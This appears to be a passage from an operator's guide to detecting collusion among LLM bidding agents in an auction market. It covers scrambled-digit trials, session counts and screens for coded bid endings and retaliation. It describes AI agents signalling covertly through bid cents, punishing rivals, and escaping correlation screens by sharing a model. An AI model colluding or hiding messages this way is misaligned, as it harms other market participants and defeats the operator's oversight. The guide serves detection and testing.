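Suppose an agent bids $47.06 on lot 3 to warn a rival away from lot 6. In the scrambled version, the rival might see $47.81. The operator still uses the real bid to decide who wins and what they pay. In every version, it calculates the next minimum bid from only the whole-dollar part of the bid, so the minimum does not reveal the cents.

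The visible and scrambled versions differ only in the cents that rivals see. If prices are lower in the visible version, agents were reacting to those digits. Comparing only the visible and hidden versions would not show this, because hiding bids also prevents uncoded retaliation and stops honest bidders from learning from each other.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Visible prices are lower than scrambled prices | Agents react to the digits | A menu or a rounded display |
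| Visible and scrambled prices are equal, and both are lower than hidden prices | Agents react to who bids on what | Anonymity, a clock or sealed bids |
| All three are equally far below the competitive price | Agents hold back without watching each other | More bidders or a higher reserve price |
| Hidden prices are the lowest | Agents bid too little when they have less information | Private feedback |

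Random digits can change behaviour even if the real ones carried no message. In the games run by Buscemi and colleagues, random numbers disrupted cooperation between Mistral Large agents. An operator can check for this with a fourth version that shows cents from the same agent's bids in other sessions, which look normal but are unrelated to the current auction. If prices rise in this version too, the original digits probably mattered.

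Finding no difference is convincing only if the test can detect a code when agents use one. The operator can check this by giving two agents a code in their prompts and telling them to use it. If prices still don't fall, either the code doesn't help the agents or the trial is too small to show its effect.

The trial should also include agents that already know how to collude. Li and Plott (2009), in *Tacit Collusion in Auctions and Conditions for its Facilitation and Prevention*, created a laboratory auction in which people could easily see how to divide the items. They quickly began to collude and continued after rule changes that should have made collusion harder. Only a private change in what the participants wanted ended the collusion. A remedy that works on newly started agents may therefore fail in a market that has been open for months, so the operator should also test introducing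 it partway through a session.

The trial should also offer realistic gains from colluding. Sherstyuk, in *Collusion in private value ascending price auctions*, found that people could still collude under a strict rule for raising bids if they had enough to gain. A trial in which agents compete for a few cents might miss such collusion. The trial should also have as many serious bidders per lot as the real market, because in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* LLM agents held out together only in small groups.

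Operators should record prices and efficiency separately. *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions* (Noussair and Seres, 2017) presents a model in which explicit collusion improves average efficiency when an item's value is partly common to all bidders.

Average results can also hide rare but serious failures. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) addresses this by simulating each market twice. In one version, bidders choose their most profitable response. In the other, they choose the response that most damages the market while giving up no more than 5 percent of their best possible profit. An operator could run a similar trial by telling some agents to cause as much harm as they can within that limit.

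### Choosing the trial bidders

The best agents for a trial are the ones that will use the market, with their real prompts, tools and memory. Whether they behave like people matters mainly when the operator wants to apply findings from human auctions or expects people to bid alongside the agents.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* compares five models with people in seven kinds of auction. Each model bid only against copies of itself. This selection of the results gives the average error as a percentage of the average benchmark bid:

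| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted well which auctions people find harder. Like people, they made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and they did better with a clock wherever there were enough bids to tell. However, they predicted the size and direction of people's errors poorly. Among people who missed the honest bid in second-price auctions with private values, about 92 percent bid too high, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's wrong bids were too low.

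A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for people. GPT-5-mini made almost no errors in private-value auctions, so its results could not show which of those auctions people find harder. The small model Llama-3-8B made large errors and ranked the auctions in the opposite order from people. The researchers recommend using several models to narrow down the candidate designs, then testing the remaining designs on people.

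GPT-5-mini's accuracy is useful for an agent marketplace because, if agents normally bid almost exactly as theory predicts, low prices in a trial are more likely to come from coordination than from mistakes. But GPT-5-mini still had trouble with common-value auctions, and newer models need their own tests.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, also found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents depart from equilibrium in common-value auctions. They bid too aggressively when their estimates were high and suffered the winner's curse, though less so when they could see past results. The study, which used simulated bidders in place of people, found that the textbook equilibrium strategy may not be the best response to aggressive LLM agents. When values are uncertain, a trial should therefore compare prices with those in its own hidden version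 as well as with the theoretical price.

The two studies differ on whether experience helps. In repeated sealed auctions, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* found no meaningful learning from past results. Its main experiments used separate auctions with no memory between them, so they provide little evidence about collusion, which often depends on what happened in earlier auctions. Agents in a trial should have the same memory they will have in the real market.

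In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), LLM agents and 216 people achieved similar total gains from trade but used different strategies. An operator should therefore read the agents' bids as well as the final scores.

### How many sessions to run

LLM agents can behave differently when given the same inputs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. Success rates for the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs, and they varied even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. An operator therefore can't rely on comparing prices from a single run of each version.

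The number of runs depends on the difference the operator wants to detect, δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, each version needs about

15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs. Halving the difference to be detected therefore requires four times as many runs.

The metal market of Agrawal and colleagues gives an idea of σ for prices. If the confidence intervals they report for ten sessions of each version reflect differences between sessions, the standard deviation was about $3.90 with chat and $2.80 without it, or $3.40 when combined. A similar market would need this many sessions:

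| Difference in average price | Sessions of each version |
|---|---|
| $1 | 182 |
| $2 | 46 |
| $2.81, the observed effect of chat | 23 |
| $5 | 8 |

Ten sessions were therefore too few to reliably detect a price effect as small as the one observed. The spread also varied a lot between versions (it was only about $0.60 with pressure from the chief executive), so an operator should run a small pilot before choosing the trial's size.

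Experiments with people suggest that hidden messages alone may have only a small effect on prices. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017), bidders in one-off sealed auctions could talk freely, yet prices fell only a little. When they could also pay each other, more than 70 percent of auctions ended close to the minimum price. The trial should therefore let agents pay each other if they can do so in the real market.

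The operator should count sessions, not rounds or bids, because what happens in one round affects the next. It can reduce the number of sessions needed by using the same set of values in every version and comparing the results in pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons. If prices in paired sessions have a correlation of 0.75, pairing cuts the number of sessions needed to a quarter, from 182 to 46 for detecting a $1 difference. Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, and a stricter 1 percent limit on that chance requires about 50 percent more sessions.

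Such trials are affordable. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* reports spending less than $400 on over 5,000 GPT-4o bidders, or at most 8 cents each. Testing three versions in 46 sessions each, with eight agents each making one decision per round for 20 rounds per session, would take about 22,000 decisions. At 8 cents per decision, that comes to less than $1,800, though agents with long memories would cost more.

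### Screening live bids

Once the market is open, the operator can look for unusual patterns in the bids. The simplest screen counts how often each agent uses each price ending. The count should be separate for each day, because some patterns change over time. TransCanada's price endings in Alberta, for example, followed the calendar, so they would have looked more varied over a month than on any one day.

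The operator should compare an agent with its own past behaviour, because models differ in how random their numbers normally look. Buscemi and colleagues warn that entropy scores cannot be compared between models, partly because providers use different default settings.

Unusual endings can be innocent. Cramton and Schwartz set aside 1,551 bids ending in 1 as mostly harmless, although 1 was also the market number for Aberdeen, South Dakota. Only slightly more than 90 bids ending in market numbers were part of code bids. A screen that flagged just these two groups would have been correct for only about one flag in 18.

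A better screen checks whether one agent's digits predict what a rival does next. The operator can group the bid endings into a few categories and measure their mutual information with the rival's next choice, such as staying on a lot or leaving it. It can then apply the shuffling test that Buscemi and colleagues used, moving the first agent's bids in whole days so that the bids within each day stay in order. In a clock auction, the operator can replace the digits with the round in which an agent left a lot.

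How the operator groups the numbers matters. Looking only at the most common number in each message might have made random messages seem less informative than they were, so Buscemi and colleagues repeated their test after sorting messages into four groups by average value. With random numbers, 3 of 53 tests were significant, about what chance would produce, compared with 28 of 117 tests with the agents' own numbers.

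Eight agents form 56 pairs of possible sender and receiver. If the operator tests each pair every day with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it will get about 2.8 false alarms on a day when nobody is signalling. If one pair is signalling and the test has a 90 percent chance of catching it, only about a quarter of the flags will be right. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent a day, each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent. A test that shuffles whole days needs at least a week of data to reach that rate, because six days can be arranged in only 720 ways, which allows a rate no lower than about 0.14 percent.

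More data won't remove every false alarm, because honest bidders often react to the same events. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* studied 77,684 bids by 39 bidders for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum network. After allowing for public information, the researchers measured how closely each pair's bids moved together. To flag no more than 5 percent of presumably independent pairs, a screen would need a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Using thirty times as many rounds for the same pairs hardly changed the correlations, because they were real and not due to sampling error.

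That threshold may be far too high to detect agents that are linked only by a shared model. The same study ran bidding agents on 20 models from 19 developers. Pairs of agents with the same model but different prompts had an average correlation of 0.053, and pairs on different models had almost none. Screening one agent at a time would do no better, because if two agents share a random influence that changes every round, each agent's bids can look perfectly competitive when examined alone.

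Correlated bids are more useful for counting independent decision-makers, because they are good evidence that two accounts have the same operator. At a threshold of 0.80, the screen found 23 of the 24 pairs known to share an operator and flagged 5.4 percent of the other pairs. Grouping 40 bidder accounts by operator left 23 separate bidders and more than tripled the measured concentration of the market. The operator of the computing market could require owners to declare all their accounts and which model each agent uses, then check the declarations against the bids.

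Retaliation without codes needs a different search. Cramton and Schwartz's program flagged a bid if it met three conditions:

1. The bidder had not bid on any licence in that market during the previous ten rounds.
2. The rival it outbid had taken the high bid on another licence from it within the previous two rounds.
3. The bidder had also bid on that other licence within two rounds of the suspected punishment.

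The program flagged 559 bids after round 40. Cramton and Schwartz checked them by hand and dropped those with an unclear motive, such as when the two companies were competing in several markets at once. That left the 37 bouts, which include some code bids from earlier rounds. The bouts affected 75 licences, so even if each licence accounted for one flagged bid, more than eight in ten flags were false alarms.

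The program did much worse early in the auction, flagging 1,397 bids in rounds 10 to 40, or about 45 a round, compared with two or three a round later. Bidders were still moving between many licences, and much of that movement looked like retaliation. In a market with only 20 rounds a day, every round might look like the early part of the FCC's auction. A better search would use several days of bids to check whether an agent had ever shown interest in a lot.

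An operator can use its trials to measure how often the search is wrong. Agents in the hidden version can't see whom to punish, so most of the flags there will be coincidences. The operator can measure how many real cases the search catches by running it on sessions with a planted code or an instruction to retaliate.

Because so many flags are false alarms, a flag should not lead directly to a fine. The operator could instead switch the affected lots to sealed bidding for a few days and watch what happens to their prices. This would do little harm to innocent agents, who would mainly lose the ability to see each other's bids.
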